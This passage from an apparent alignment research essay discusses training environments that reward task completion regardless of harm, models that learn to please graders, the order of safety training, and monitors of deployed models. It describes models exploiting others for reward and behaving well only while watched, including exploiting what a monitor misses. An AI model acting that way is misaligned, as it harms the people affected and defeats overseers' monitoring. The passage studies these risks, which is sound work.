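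Many training environments don't grade conduct. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the example of a test environment in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. Completing the task then always earns reward, no matter whom it harms. Adding more environments of this kind makes training more varied but also gives agents more chances to earn reward by exploiting others.

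Alignment tests also have graders, so a model that had become better at guessing what graders want could improve across many of them. The results from OpenAI and from Samyani and Jozdien are therefore compatible with either motive. A useful next step would be to give the trained models opposite beliefs about their graders, as Højmark and colleagues did.

One reply to the pessimists is that the order of training matters. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that RL can evaluate only the motives a model tries out. If a model already treats others well because it cares about them, and is rewarded highly for it, training may strengthen the caring along with the behaviour. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a related "rich-get-richer" effect, which could favour whichever motive is common at the start. This suggests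 teaching concern for weaker parties before the heaviest RL. The late version of o3 had no safety training, so its results don't show how well such preparation would hold up.

Developers could also keep a grader in place after training. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a released model as a grader, so a model that aims to please graders might keep treating people well as long as it believed a competent monitor was watching. But it would be aiming to look good to the monitor, and monitors miss some exploitation, as the detectors of Jiang and colleagues did. A model that learned what its monitor misses could exploit people in those ways.
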